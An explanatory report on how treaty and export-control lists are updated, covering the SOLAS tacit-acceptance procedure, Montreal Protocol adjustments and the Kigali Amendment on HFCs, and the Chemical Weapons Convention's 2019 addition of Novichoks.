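# Fast procedures for updating technology control lists and closing loopholes

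## What is a technical amendment, and how can its speed be measured?

A technical amendment is a change to a list, annex or threshold made by a simpler procedure than the one for changing the treaty or law itself. Governments need such procedures because they control technology largely by listing it. A treaty or statute contains a general restriction, and a control list names the items, substances, organisations or practices the restriction covers. The Chemical Weapons Convention has schedules of chemicals, the Montreal Protocol has annexes of gases, and US export law has one list of goods and another of foreign organisations. Many entries carry a numerical threshold above which the rule applies, such as a level of chip performance or an amount of computation used to train an AI model.

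Technology control lists go out of date. Products appear that nobody thought to list, and sellers and buyers who lose money under a control have a strong incentive to look for something just outside it. If each update required renegotiating the treaty or passing a new law, most would arrive years late.

### Why regimes draw lines, and why lines invite redesign

A ban on anything that "could help build weapons" would leave exporters and prosecutors unsure what it covered. With a list, an exporter can check a product before signing a contract, and a customs officer can compare a shipment with a data sheet. A shared list also helps governments treat the same product the same way, which would be unlikely without a common text. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that coordinate their export controls on conventional arms and on dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods with military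 uses. According to the World Trade Organization (WTO), Wassenaar members agree on the lists and then apply them through their own national controls.

When a published threshold is precise, engineers can see exactly what to change to fall outside it. A precise threshold also leaves out cases that carry the same risk. A recent chapter of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety, covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage and upwards that carry more than 12 "industrial personnel", such as offshore wind technicians. The code behind that chapter, which Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO) reprinted in *Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (2026), acknowledges that smaller ships may carry just as many of these workers, and leaves it to each flag state to apply the rules to them as far as practicable. The code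 also states that the older definitions had no category for such workers. That gap need not have involved evasion, since the offshore industry grew while the categories stayed the same.

### Why an ordinary amendment takes years

Here, an "amendment" that isn't called "technical" is a change to a treaty's text that binds only the states that ratify it. Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980), an amending agreement does not bind an existing party that declines to join it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. So a government that votes for an amendment at a conference must still ratify it at home, often through its parliament. Many treaties also provide that an amendment takes effect for nobody until some share of the parties, commonly two thirds, has ratified it.

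The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material originally covered material in international transport. In July 2005 its parties adopted an amendment extending it to domestic facilities, storage and transport. Two-thirds of the parties had joined the amendment only by April 2016, when Nicaragua became the 102nd state to do so, and it entered into force a month later with 50 parties still outside it, according to World Nuclear News' *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force* (2016). The count has since reached 136, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*. Such delays can occur without any opposition, simply because ratification is no one's top priority.

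A treaty can be slow to amend even if its amendments bind members that have not ratified them, because collecting enough acceptances takes time. Amendments to the founding convention of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, bind every member once two thirds have accepted them. Members adopted one in November 1991 to give a committee a formal place in the convention, but it entered into force only in December 2008, according to i-law's *Amendments to the IMO Convention*. Another, from 1993, took nine years, by the dates in the United Nations' *Amendments to the Convention on the International Maritime Organization*.

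### Five faster routes

Some treaties therefore separate the main text from the technical parts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft, cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sets less stringent approval rules for administrative and technical changes than for amendments. The draft suggests that similar language could give an AI treaty some flexibility. Five such routes are relevant here, ordered roughly from the most consent required to the least.

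The most demanding procedure is consensus revision of a non-binding list, which the Wassenaar Arrangement uses. Its commitments are political, so a change to the lists needs no ratification, but any one member can block the change by objecting. Once the members agree, each still has to write the new entry into its own regulations.

Under a qualified-majority decision, the parties vote and the result binds all of them, including those who voted no. The Montreal Protocol's adjustments are the best-known case. States consent to the procedure once, when they ratify the treaty that contains it.

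Under an opt-out procedure, also called tacit acceptance, a change binds every state that does not object by a deadline. The procedure's place in the order is debatable because a state that objects can stay outside the new rule, which a majority decision would not allow. But it requires nothing further of indifferent states, which are the ones that hold up ratification.

A delegated act lets the European Commission, rather than individual national governments, change non-essential parts of an EU law, such as certain provisions of the AI Act. EU legislators must first authorise the Commission to do this, and either the Parliament or the Council can veto the result.

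An executive rule needs the least consent because a single government agency can change its own regulation. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, can issue an interim final rule that takes effect before the public comments on it. Foreign governments have no vote on the rule, but they do not have to apply it.

Requiring consent slows amendments, but it can also protect a treaty or be necessary for it to work. The superintelligence draft requires consensus in its executive council to relax a threshold, on the reasoning that a treaty that is hard to amend is also hard to weaken under short-term pressure. In some agreements, a vote cannot replace consent. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes building compliance mechanisms into AI chips. Countries would have to renegotiate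 the thresholds continuously, because nothing in the scheme could stop a state with its own chip industry from making unprotected chips above the agreed line, even if other states outvoted it.

### The maritime opt-out procedure

The IMO began using tacit acceptance after ratification had failed. Governments adopted amendments to the 1960 version of SOLAS six times between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to enter into force, according to IMO's *Conventions*.

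The 1974 version has a different procedure for most of its technical annex. Its Article VIII, which acts.co.za's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* (1951) reproduces from a schedule to South African law, works in this order:

1. The IMO circulates a proposed change at least six months before its safety committee considers it.
2. The committee adopts it by two thirds of the governments present and voting, with at least a third of all parties in the room.
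3. An objection period runs, by default for two years and never for less than one. The change fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if objectors hold at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.
4. Six months later the change binds everyone who did not object. A government may still exempt itself for a year.

The convention's articles and the first chapter of its annex stay outside this procedure and need positive acceptance from two thirds of the parties.

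The legal minimum from adoption to entry into force is thus 18 months, and the IMO gives 18 to 24 months as the usual time. The chapter on industrial personnel fell within that range. The committee adopted it on 10 November 2022, the objection period ended on 1 January 2024, and the chapter took effect on 1 July 2024. Other amendments take longer, partly because IMO's *Guidance on entry into force of amendments to the 1974 SOLAS Convention* (2014) groups changes into a four-year cycle, with exceptions for cases such as a serious accident that is likely to recur. Under that guidance, an ordinary change that narrowly missed the July 2018 cut-off would have waited until January 2024. Practice has been looser than the guidance. A second FCDO volume of June 2026 lists resolutions that all took effect on 1 January 2026, a date outside the cycle. Most came from the safety committee, which had adopted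 them about 19 to 38 months earlier.

Tacit acceptance shortens only the time between adoption and entry into force. In April 2025 IMO members approved the text of a Net-Zero Framework, a fuel standard and carbon-pricing system for ships, intending to adopt it that October. Tacit acceptance, which takes at least 16 months from adoption for a pollution rule of this kind, could then have brought it into force late in 2027. Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions* reported that the United States and Saudi Arabia proposed switching to explicit acceptance at the October meeting. The shipowners' association BIMCO judged that the switch would have made entry into force uncertain and probably much later, "if it happened at all". Members never voted on the switch, because Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn and the meeting was suspended for a year,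 according to BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025). On 4 December 2026 members postponed adoption again, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). By then they had a weaker text, and Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) put the earliest start for any measures at 2029. A carbon price is a much bigger change than a lifejacket standard, but opponents evidently thought the acceptance procedure was important enough to contest.

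### Closure time and its four stages

Counting from adoption, as the IMO's 18 to 24 months does, flatters a procedure. What matters to someone relying on a control is how long the hole stayed open. Closure time is the time from the first documented exploitation of a gap to the date on which the rule closing it binds. It divides into four stages:

- **exploitation to recognition**, while the evasion goes on and the responsible officials have not yet identified it as a gap in the rule;
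- **recognition to proposal**, while someone works out a fix and finds a government or agency to sponsor it;
- **proposal to decision**, the stage that voting rules govern;
- **decision to binding national law**, which includes objection periods, grace periods and the drafting of domestic regulations.

To see how the stages add up, suppose a treaty restricts exports of industrial lasers of 500 watts or more, and a manufacturer releases a 490-watt model that does the same job.

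| Date | Event | Time since previous event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 March 2021 | First documented export of the 490-watt laser to a restricted buyer | – |
| 1 September 2022 | A member government's analysts identify the pattern | 18 months |
| 1 March 2023 | That government proposes a 300-watt threshold | 6 months |
| 1 June 2023 | The parties adopt it by majority vote | 3 months |
| 1 December 2024 | The new threshold binds in the exporting country's law | 18 months |

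The vote came three months after the proposal, which is quick for diplomacy, but closing the loophole still took 45 months. Abolishing the decision stage would have cut that to 42 months, while spotting the exports after six months instead of 18 would have cut it to 33. And if the manufacturer needs a year to design a 290-watt model and starts on the day the proposal becomes public, the replacement goes on sale nine months before the new rule becomes binding.

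The last stage is easy to overlook because news coverage tends to stop at the vote. In June 2025 the IMO's safety committee adopted new SOLAS rules on the ladders and other gear that pilots use to board ships. The rules enter into force on 1 January 2028, some 30 months later, and the Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore (2025) told shipowners that it would implement them through national regulations. The committee encouraged governments to apply the rules early (IMO, *Voluntary early implementation of the amendments to SOLAS regulation V/23*, 2025). Early application may well protect some pilots sooner, but because it is voluntary, it does not end closure time as defined here.

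The measure has three weaknesses. It starts at the first *documented* exploitation, but smugglers hide their activity, so the true interval is usually longer, and a regime with poor intelligence can look faster than one that watches closely. The end point can differ from country to country, so a figure for a multilateral list means little without stating which country's law it refers to. The measure also omits the best outcome, in which a regime closes a gap before anyone uses it, because there is then no closure time to report.

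### Three kinds of gap

According to Evans (2009), in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, export controls rest on three assumptions: that governments can know whom to control, control the movement of technology across borders, and define the items. Gaps open where one of these assumptions fails, and the kind of gap affects which stage of closure is likely to be slow.

An *unlisted substitute* is a different item that has the same function as a listed one, such as a new chemical with the effect of a banned chemical. The list's definition fails to cover the substitute because it names specific items instead of the dangerous things they do. Recognition is likely to be slow, since someone has to discover the substitute and establish what it does before a regime can describe it in an entry.

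A *product designed just under a threshold* is usually easier to notice, because the manufacturer often advertises the specification, and a figure of 490 is obviously close to a limit of 500. Proposing an amendment is harder. A lower threshold catches more civilian products, so firms and their governments resist it, and the manufacturer can design around the new number too. Changing what the threshold measures may last longer than lowering it, but takes more technical work.

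With a *new legal person or route of access*, the item stays the same but the buyer or the means of access changes. For example, a listed company sets up a subsidiary under another name, or a customer who may not import a machine rents time on one abroad. Adding a name to a list takes little technical argument, so the decision can be fast. But registering another company can be even faster, so a regime that simply adds each new company to the list may record short closure times for years while the original buyer keeps getting the goods.

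## How does the Montreal Protocol tighten controls without ratification, and why did HFCs need an amendment?

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty that limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every country has joined it. The best known of these chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which once cooled most refrigerators and propelled most hairspray. Industry replaced many CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage ozone less, and later replaced both with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage ozone but are strong greenhouse gases.

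The parties have repeatedly tightened the limits on CFCs and HCFCs by adjustment, which does not require ratification. HFCs were not on the Protocol's list, so limiting them required an amendment, which took nearly ten years from the first proposals to the first limits.

### Article 2(9), step by step

Article 2(9) contains the adjustment procedure. In the consolidated text, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2019), it works like this:

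1. The Protocol's secretariat sends a proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must base their decision on assessments by the Protocol's expert panels.
2. At the meeting, the parties try to reach consensus.
3. If they fail, they can vote. An adjustment needs two thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries that vote and a majority of the other countries that vote.
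4. The UN Secretary-General, as keeper of the treaty, notifies every party of the decision.
5. Six months after that notice the adjustment binds all parties, including any that voted against it, unless the decision sets another date.

The separate majorities stop either group from imposing a decision on the other. Suppose 150 parties vote, 110 of them developing countries. The developing countries could reach the two-thirds threshold of 100 votes alone, but the adjustment would still fail unless at least 21 of the other 40 parties supported it. The 1987 rule instead required the two thirds to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, which favoured the heaviest users, then mostly rich countries. The parties replaced that requirement with the two group majorities in a 1990 amendment, published by the Ozone Secretariat.

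The parties have never used the voting rule. During a dispute over committee seats in July 2026, the secretariat's head hoped for consensus because a vote would have been the first in the Protocol's history, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). The parties settled that dispute by acclamation. Adjustments formally require only a qualified majority, but in practice the parties have adopted them by consensus, with a vote available if talks fail. It's hard to measure how much the threat of a vote has mattered, but a lone objector to an adjustment, unlike one in the Wassenaar Arrangement, knows that the others can go ahead anyway.

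Adjustments take effect fairly quickly once the parties agree. The first, adopted on 29 June 1990, took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Those of November 1992 took effect the following September. Most of those adopted on 7 December 1995 were due to take effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996), and those of September 1997 took effect on 4 June 1998. The interval was eight to ten months each time. Proposals must also circulate six months in advance, so the minimum time from proposal to binding rule has been about 14 to 16 months. The parties normally meet once a year, so a proposal that misses the six-month deadline usually waits another year.

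### What an adjustment can and cannot change

An adjustment can change three things. The most important is how much countries must reduce a listed chemical, and by when. The parties can also revise a chemical's ozone-depleting potential, which compares the damage it does per kilogram with that of a reference CFC. Countries multiply tonnes by this number to calculate their production and consumption, so a new value changes how much the chemical counts relative to others. Since 2019 the parties have also been able to revise global warming potentials, which compare the heat a gas traps over a century with that trapped by carbon dioxide.

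An adjustment cannot add a chemical to the list or remove one. Under Article 2(10), those changes must go through the amendment procedure of the Vienna Convention, the framework treaty behind the Protocol, and amendments need ratification. Although adjustments are "binding on all parties", they have no effect on a country that has not ratified the amendment that brought the chemical under control, because that country has no schedule for the chemical to tighten.

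At their 1990 London meeting, the parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment. The adjustments bound all parties in March 1991. The amendment, which added ten more CFCs and two solvents to the list, entered into force 17 months later, in August 1992, and only for the countries that had ratified it.

### The adjustments since 1990

The parties have adopted adjustments at seven meetings. The table gives one main change from each.

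| Meeting | A main change |
| --- | --- |
| London, June 1990 | Turned the planned cuts in CFCs into a phase-out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | Brought the developed countries' CFC phase-out forward to 1996 |
| Vienna, December 1995 | Lowered the developed countries' cap on HCFCs |
| Montreal, September 1997 | Set a baseline for developing countries' production of CFCs and halons, which are fire-extinguishing chemicals |
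| Beijing, November–December 1999 | Set a 2010 end date for the CFCs that developed countries still made for developing ones |
| Montreal, September 2007 | Accelerated the HCFC phase-out |
| Quito, November 2018 | Slightly widened the uses of developed countries' remaining HCFC allowance |

Some adjustments change only a few words. One from 1995, in *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, replaces "Three point one" with "Two point eight", a percentage in the formula for each developed country's HCFC cap. Others changed the treaty's aim from cutting CFC consumption to ending it. In 1987 the parties had agreed only to halve consumption by the late 1990s. After two rounds of adjustments, which no parliament had to ratify, developed countries had to stop consuming the original CFCs by 1996, except for uses the parties agreed were essential.

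The Quito adjustment is a reminder that the same procedure can also loosen a control, although the parties have mostly used it to tighten.

### The 2007 decision on HCFCs

HCFCs are the best example of an adjustment tightening controls on a large and growing industry. The parties had added them to the list by amendment in 1992, but developing countries had decades to comply, and their production was rising quickly. By 2007 several governments, including some in developing countries, wanted earlier dates. Argentina's environment minister at the time worked to pass the adjustment, according to the Institute for Governance and Sustainable Development (IGSD, 2026), which campaigns for faster cuts in climate pollutants.

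The meeting opened on 17 September 2007, so proposals had to be in circulation by 17 March. The parties agreed by consensus that week, and the new schedule became binding in May 2008.

| HCFC limit | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developing countries: freeze | 2016 | 2013 |
| Developing countries: interim cuts | None | 10% by 2015, 35% by 2020, 67.5% by 2025 |
| Developing countries: phase-out | 2040 | 2030, with a small servicing allowance until 2040 |
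| Developed countries: cut due in 2010 | 65% | 75% |
| Developed countries: phase-out | 2030 | 2020, with a 0.5% servicing allowance until 2030 |

The change for developed countries was smaller than it looks in the table, because the old schedule already limited them to 0.5% of their baseline after 2020. Developing countries gave up much more. Their final deadline moved ten years earlier, and they accepted three interim cuts where there had been none. In return, the parties used the same decision to promise them stable and sufficient money from the Multilateral Fund, through which richer parties pay the extra costs of compliance.

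A rule that binds within eight months may take much longer to change what factories do. The first new limit for developing countries applied from January 2013, more than five years after the decision. The long notice gave companies time to convert production lines, and the parties probably would not have agreed without it.

### How HFCs fell outside the list

HFCs contain no chlorine or bromine, the elements that destroy ozone, so in 1987 the parties had no reason to list them. Companies that switched from CFCs to HFCs were doing what the treaty required, and the Multilateral Fund paid for some factories in developing countries to make the same switch. By 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15% a year, mainly because HFCs were replacing CFCs and HCFCs, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

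Whether an HFC helped or harmed the climate depends on which chemical it replaced. The Kigali Amendment, the 2016 agreement that eventually brought HFCs under control, lists the official warming potentials in its annexes, which the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024) reprints. CFC-12, the old refrigerator coolant, has a value of 10,900, and its usual replacement, HFC-134a, has 1,430, so the switch cut the warming effect per kilogram by 87%.

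HCFC-22, the standard coolant in air conditioners, has a global warming potential of 1,810. A common replacement is a blend of equal parts HFC-32 (675) and HFC-125 (3,500), which averages about 2,088, or 15% higher than HCFC-22. So the 2007 adjustment protected the ozone layer sooner but probably also brought forward demand for HFCs. The decision encouraged countries to choose replacements that did less harm to the climate, but the Protocol set no limit on HFCs at the time.

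### What took seven years

In 2008 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a US environmental group, was among the first to suggest amending the Protocol to control HFCs, as its staff recall in *10 Years After Kigali* (Kaur, Doniger and colleagues, 2026). The island states of Micronesia and Mauritius submitted the first formal proposal in 2009, and the United States, Canada and Mexico followed with another that year.

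For most of the next six years the parties argued about whether to negotiate at all. In November 2015, in Dubai, they agreed to work towards an amendment in 2016. They adopted it less than a year later, on 15 October 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda, after talking through the night.

India, Saudi Arabia and some other Gulf states argued that the Protocol had no mandate over gases that do not deplete ozone, and that HFCs belonged under the UN climate treaties. Those treaties already covered HFCs, and leaving them there had a practical advantage for developing countries, because the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had set them no emission limits. The Montreal Protocol's preamble can support either position, since it mentions "potential climatic effects", but only those of substances that deplete ozone. Supporters of an amendment relied on the Vienna Convention, which obliges its parties to protect people and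 the environment from adverse effects of changes to the ozone layer. They argued that this included changes in climate that affect ozone. They also pointed out that the Protocol controls chemicals where companies make and import them, which is much easier than measuring leaks from a billion appliances. To try to settle the dispute, the parties stated in the final text that the amendment does not remove HFCs from countries' climate-treaty commitments.

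Hot countries also objected on technical grounds, because some alternatives to HFCs worked less well at high outdoor temperatures and a country such as Kuwait can hardly risk weaker air conditioning. The parties agreed to a later schedule for ten countries in the Middle East and South Asia, including India, and to possible exemptions for some equipment.

Many developing countries had already paid, or received aid, to move from CFCs to HCFCs, and were about to convert again. Chemical companies in rich countries held patents on some of the newest coolants, and Indian negotiators in particular worried about paying those companies for a change that rich countries wanted. The amendment extended the Multilateral Fund to HFCs but left the patents privately owned. In July 2026 India was still citing intellectual-property barriers to newer propellants for asthma inhalers, according to the Earth Negotiations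 Bulletin.

The amendment procedure accounts for some of the delay in controlling HFCs, but most of it came from disagreement about who should bear the cost. The Vienna Convention allows two thirds of the Protocol's parties to adopt an amendment, so supporters could have called for a vote long before 2016. But a state that lost the vote could have declined to ratify while its industry kept expanding. If adjustments could add chemicals, a vote would have legally bound such states. Enforcing the result against an unwilling India would have been much harder, and after decades of consensus many parties would probably have hesitated to try.

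### From adoption to binding limits

The amendment needed only 20 ratifications, which it had more than a year before it entered into force on 1 January 2019. That low requirement avoided a long wait, but the largest producers still had to join. China and India both joined in 2021. The US Senate approved ratification in September 2022, as a blog post listed by NRDC (2024) reported at the time. By 18 November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had joined, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

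From 2033, parties to the Kigali Amendment must stop trading HFCs with countries that haven't joined it. The 22 countries still outside the amendment therefore have about six years to join or find another source of coolant, unless they can make their own.

The amendment sets limits as percentages below a baseline, with four timetables:

| Group | First limit | Later cuts from baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
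| Most developed countries | 10% cut in 2019 | 40% in 2024, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034, 85% in 2036 |
| Five countries in eastern Europe and central Asia | 5% cut in 2020 | 35% in 2025, then the same as other developed countries |
| Most developing countries | Freeze in 2024 | 10% in 2029, 30% in 2035, 50% in 2040, 80% in 2045 |
| Ten hot countries, including India | Freeze in 2028 | 10% in 2032, 20% in 2037, 30% in 2042, 85% in 2047 |

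The baselines are generous to countries that industrialised later. For most developing countries, the baseline is average HFC use in 2020–2022 plus 65% of their HCFC baseline, which leaves room for HFCs to replace HCFCs. The ten hot countries use 2024–2026 for the HFC part, so they could raise their future allowances by consuming more in those years. That incentive conflicts with the agreement's aim of reducing consumption.

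Without the amendment, HFC emissions were projected to almost triple between 2020 and 2050. The Ozone Secretariat estimates that the amendment will avoid 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100, and IISD (2025), a sustainable-development institute, gives a range of 0.3 to 0.5°C. These estimates depend on how much HFC use would have grown otherwise, which nobody can observe. World HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

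### Is "loophole" the right word?

HFCs were closer to a side effect than a loophole, at least if a loophole means a way to obey a rule while defeating its purpose. The Protocol's purpose was to protect the ozone layer, and HFCs served it. Unlike the 490-watt laser in the earlier example, they were not designed to escape the list. They were an unlisted substitute, but the harm they did fell outside the treaty's original purpose. The word "loophole" fits only after the parties decided that they were responsible for the climate effects of the replacements they had encouraged.

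This makes any single closure time for HFCs rather arbitrary. Counting from the first formal proposal in 2009 to January 2019 gives nearly ten years. Counting from the early 1990s, when HFC-134a began to replace CFC-12, gives more than 25, although very few people then regarded it as a gap. If the end point is the first limit on Indian consumption, the gap does not close until 2028. HFCs are therefore poor evidence of how fast the Protocol can respond to evasion, but better evidence of how long it takes to extend a treaty to a harm it did not originally cover.

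### How the parties can tighten HFC limits now

The parties needed the Kigali Amendment to add HFCs to the list, but they can tighten the HFC schedules without another amendment. Developing countries' timetables are "subject to any adjustments" under Article 2(9), and developed countries' limits can be adjusted by the same procedure. A faster phase-down could in principle bind all parties to the amendment within about 14 to 16 months of a proposal, but not the 22 countries that have yet to ratify it.

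There seems to be room to tighten the HFC limits. *中国超额完成《基加利修正案》阶段履约目标* (邹 and 高, 2026), a Xinhua report, cites environment ministry figures showing that China has kept its cumulative HFC production about 1.2 billion tonnes of carbon-dioxide equivalent below its permitted level, and its use about 760 million tonnes below. These margins suggest that the early limits were loose. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a July 2026 draft of its anniversary briefing, cites studies finding that both China and India could cut demand faster than the amendment requires. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) calls the Kigali timetable "initial", and the history of CFCs partly supports that reading.

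So far the parties have not acted on it. The Ozone Secretariat's list, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*, ends with the Quito decision of 2018. In July 2025 the parties considered the servicing allowance that developing countries will have for HCFCs after 2030, an average of 2.5% of the baseline each year, and did not change it. Their November 2025 meeting produced 22 decisions, but the Ozone Secretariat reports no adjustment among the main outcomes. The parties did ask for a study of future funding needs that would include scenarios for a faster HFC phase-down, according to *An urgent need to reduce emissions*, a report by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. The main issues at their July 2026 working meeting included no proposed adjustment, although any proposal for that November's decision-making meeting should have been circulating by early May.

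Money is one likely reason. The expert panel had estimated that developing countries would need $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion from the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029 just to meet existing obligations. In November the parties agreed on $695 million, nearly half of it unspent money from earlier years. Donors had argued that the panel's estimates were too high and that previous funding had exceeded what countries could use, and the unspent money gives the second claim some support. Still, developing countries have seldom accepted earlier deadlines without more money, and as a group they can block an adjustment.

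Controlling an unlisted chemical still requires an amendment. The Kigali Amendment names 18 HFCs, and a nineteenth would need another amendment, as would hydrofluoroolefins, the lower-warming coolants now replacing HFCs. Restricting them is no longer a remote possibility, because regulators in several places are drawing up limits on PFAS, a broad family of persistent fluorinated chemicals that may include some of these replacements. The uncertainty is already affecting investment.

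In July 2026 Lesotho tried to begin the process for nitrous oxide, which it described as the last ozone-depleting substance outside the Protocol's controls. Farming is the largest human source of nitrous oxide, so controlling the gas would affect far more people than a change of coolant. Lesotho asked only for a scientific and technical assessment, and withdrew the request before the week ended.

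## Why did the Chemical Weapons Convention take 22 years to change its list of chemicals?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, bans chemical weapons and makes its parties declare the most dangerous chemicals and admit inspectors. Unlike the Montreal Protocol's parties, they can add a chemical to the treaty's list without an amendment, and the procedure takes about a year if nobody objects. The list stayed the same until November 2019, when the parties agreed on new entries. For most of those 22 years, this was because no government had proposed a change.

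Most of the new entries cover Novichoks, a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists are said to have developed late in the Cold War. In March 2018 a Novichok poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

### What listing a chemical does

The Convention already bans using any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. The lists, called schedules, serve the narrower purpose of setting what governments must declare and what inspectors may check. The schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", according to the *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the Convention's inspections.

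Schedule 1 contains chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons, such as sarin and mustard gas, and a few ingredients used in the last stage of making them. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with limited civilian uses, many of which are ingredients used in earlier stages. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was a weapon in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. Governments declare sites that handle Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above set quantities, and the OPCW inspects some of these sites.

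The rules for Schedule 1 are much stricter. A country may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total, and only for research, medicine or protection, such as testing gas masks. Beyond small laboratory amounts, it can make them only at one small-scale plant, one site for protective work, and sites for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes. Once a chemical is added, the government must declare a new facility at least 180 days before it starts work, report every year on past and planned activity, notify the OPCW of transfers to other countries, and let inspectors in, according to OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020).

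### One year if nobody objects

Paragraph 4 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* requires every change to the list of chemicals to go through the simplified procedure in paragraph 5. Only a party to the Convention can start this procedure, so the OPCW's staff and scientific advisers cannot. The table compares the procedure's deadlines with the dates of the main Novichok proposal, which the United States, Canada and the Netherlands made jointly.

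| Step | Deadline | Novichok proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A party sends its text to the OPCW's Director-General | None | 16 October 2018 |
| The Director-General circulates an evaluation | 60 days after receiving the text | 14 December 2018 |
| The Executive Council, a smaller elected body, recommends adoption or rejection | 90 days after receipt of the text | 14 January 2019 |
| Any party may object | 90 days after receiving the recommendation | Russia objected on 9 April 2019 |
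| If anyone objects, the Conference of all the parties decides | Its next session | 27 November 2019 |
| The Director-General notifies the parties of the approval | None | 10 December 2019 |
| The change binds every party | 180 days after notification, unless the Council or Conference chooses another period | 7 June 2020 |

This is an opt-out procedure, but unlike in shipping law, a government cannot exempt itself from the new rule by objecting. If it objects, the Conference decides the question, and the decision binds the objector too. The Conference tries to reach consensus but can decide by two thirds of those voting, so one state can delay a new entry but not veto it. An ordinary amendment to the Convention, by contrast, fails if a single state votes against it, and every state that voted in favour must ratify it before it takes effect.

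Officials used nearly all the time they had. The evaluation came on day 59 and the Council's recommendation on day 90. If Russia had not objected, the new entries would have bound all member states by about mid-October 2019, a year after the proposal. The objection delayed them by roughly eight months.

### Two decades without a proposal

Chemists from the Soviet programme described Novichoks publicly in the 1990s. The earliest public source cited in Kelle's *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* dates from October 1995, 18 months before the Convention took effect. One of the chemists, Vil Mirzayanov, published chemical structures in his 2008 memoir.

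The OPCW's scientific advisers considered these reports in 2011 and could not confirm any of them. Different authors gave different structures for the same agents, and there was no experimental data for many of the compounds. Some structures appeared in Soviet papers and patents from around 1970, but those did not mention weapons.

The treaty's members never formally decided to leave Novichoks off the list. By Kelle's account, no government raised a possible change to the schedules until Guatemala did in April 2018. The governments that knew the most about Novichoks probably had reasons to keep quiet. By speaking up, Russia would have drawn attention to a programme that Britain accuses it of never declaring, and a Western government would have revealed its intelligence and confirmed which structures worked. Even after Salisbury, when the Director-General asked all parties for information,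 only Russia publicly acknowledged replying. It sent published papers and patents that had featured in claims that Western states invented the agents.

### From Salisbury to one fall of the gavel

Sergei Skripal and his daughter were attacked on 4 March 2018, and on 12 April the OPCW reported that its designated laboratories had confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. In late June Dawn Sturgess, who lived in nearby Amesbury, sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle and fell ill within 15 minutes. She died nine days later (Costanzi and Koblentz 2020, *Updating the CWC*).

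In April, Italy asked the OPCW's staff to work towards proposing measures, and Russia recommended that the Director-General draft changes to the schedules. Neither submitted its own proposal, and Kelle thinks they did not fully understand that a party to the convention had to submit one. In early July, the scientific advisers recommended considering new entries. The three sponsors submitted their proposal in October, more than seven months after the attack.

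The Council recommended the proposal by consensus in January 2019; Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not oppose it. Russia had submitted a rival package of five groups of chemicals on 29 November 2018. Two groups overlapped with the sponsors' proposal, and a third was a single related compound. The fourth consisted of 14 structures of the kind found in the old Soviet papers. The fifth came from US Army patents of the 1980s and was unrelated to Novichoks, although listing it would have been a reminder that the Soviet Union was not alone in researching chemical weapons.

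The Director-General found that the fourth group did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Since Russia had submitted the five groups as a package, the Council voted in February to reject them all. On 9 April Russia objected to the approval of the sponsors' proposal, and Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's, which sent both proposals to the Conference.

The two sides negotiated over the summer. In September, Russia dropped the disputed group but wanted to merge the rest with the sponsors' text, and the sponsors refused. OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records the adoption of the sponsors' proposal on 27 November, and OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records the adoption of Russia's on the same day. The chair approved both with one fall of the gavel, so neither side had to go first. The approval took a few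 seconds and people in the room applauded, according to CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019).

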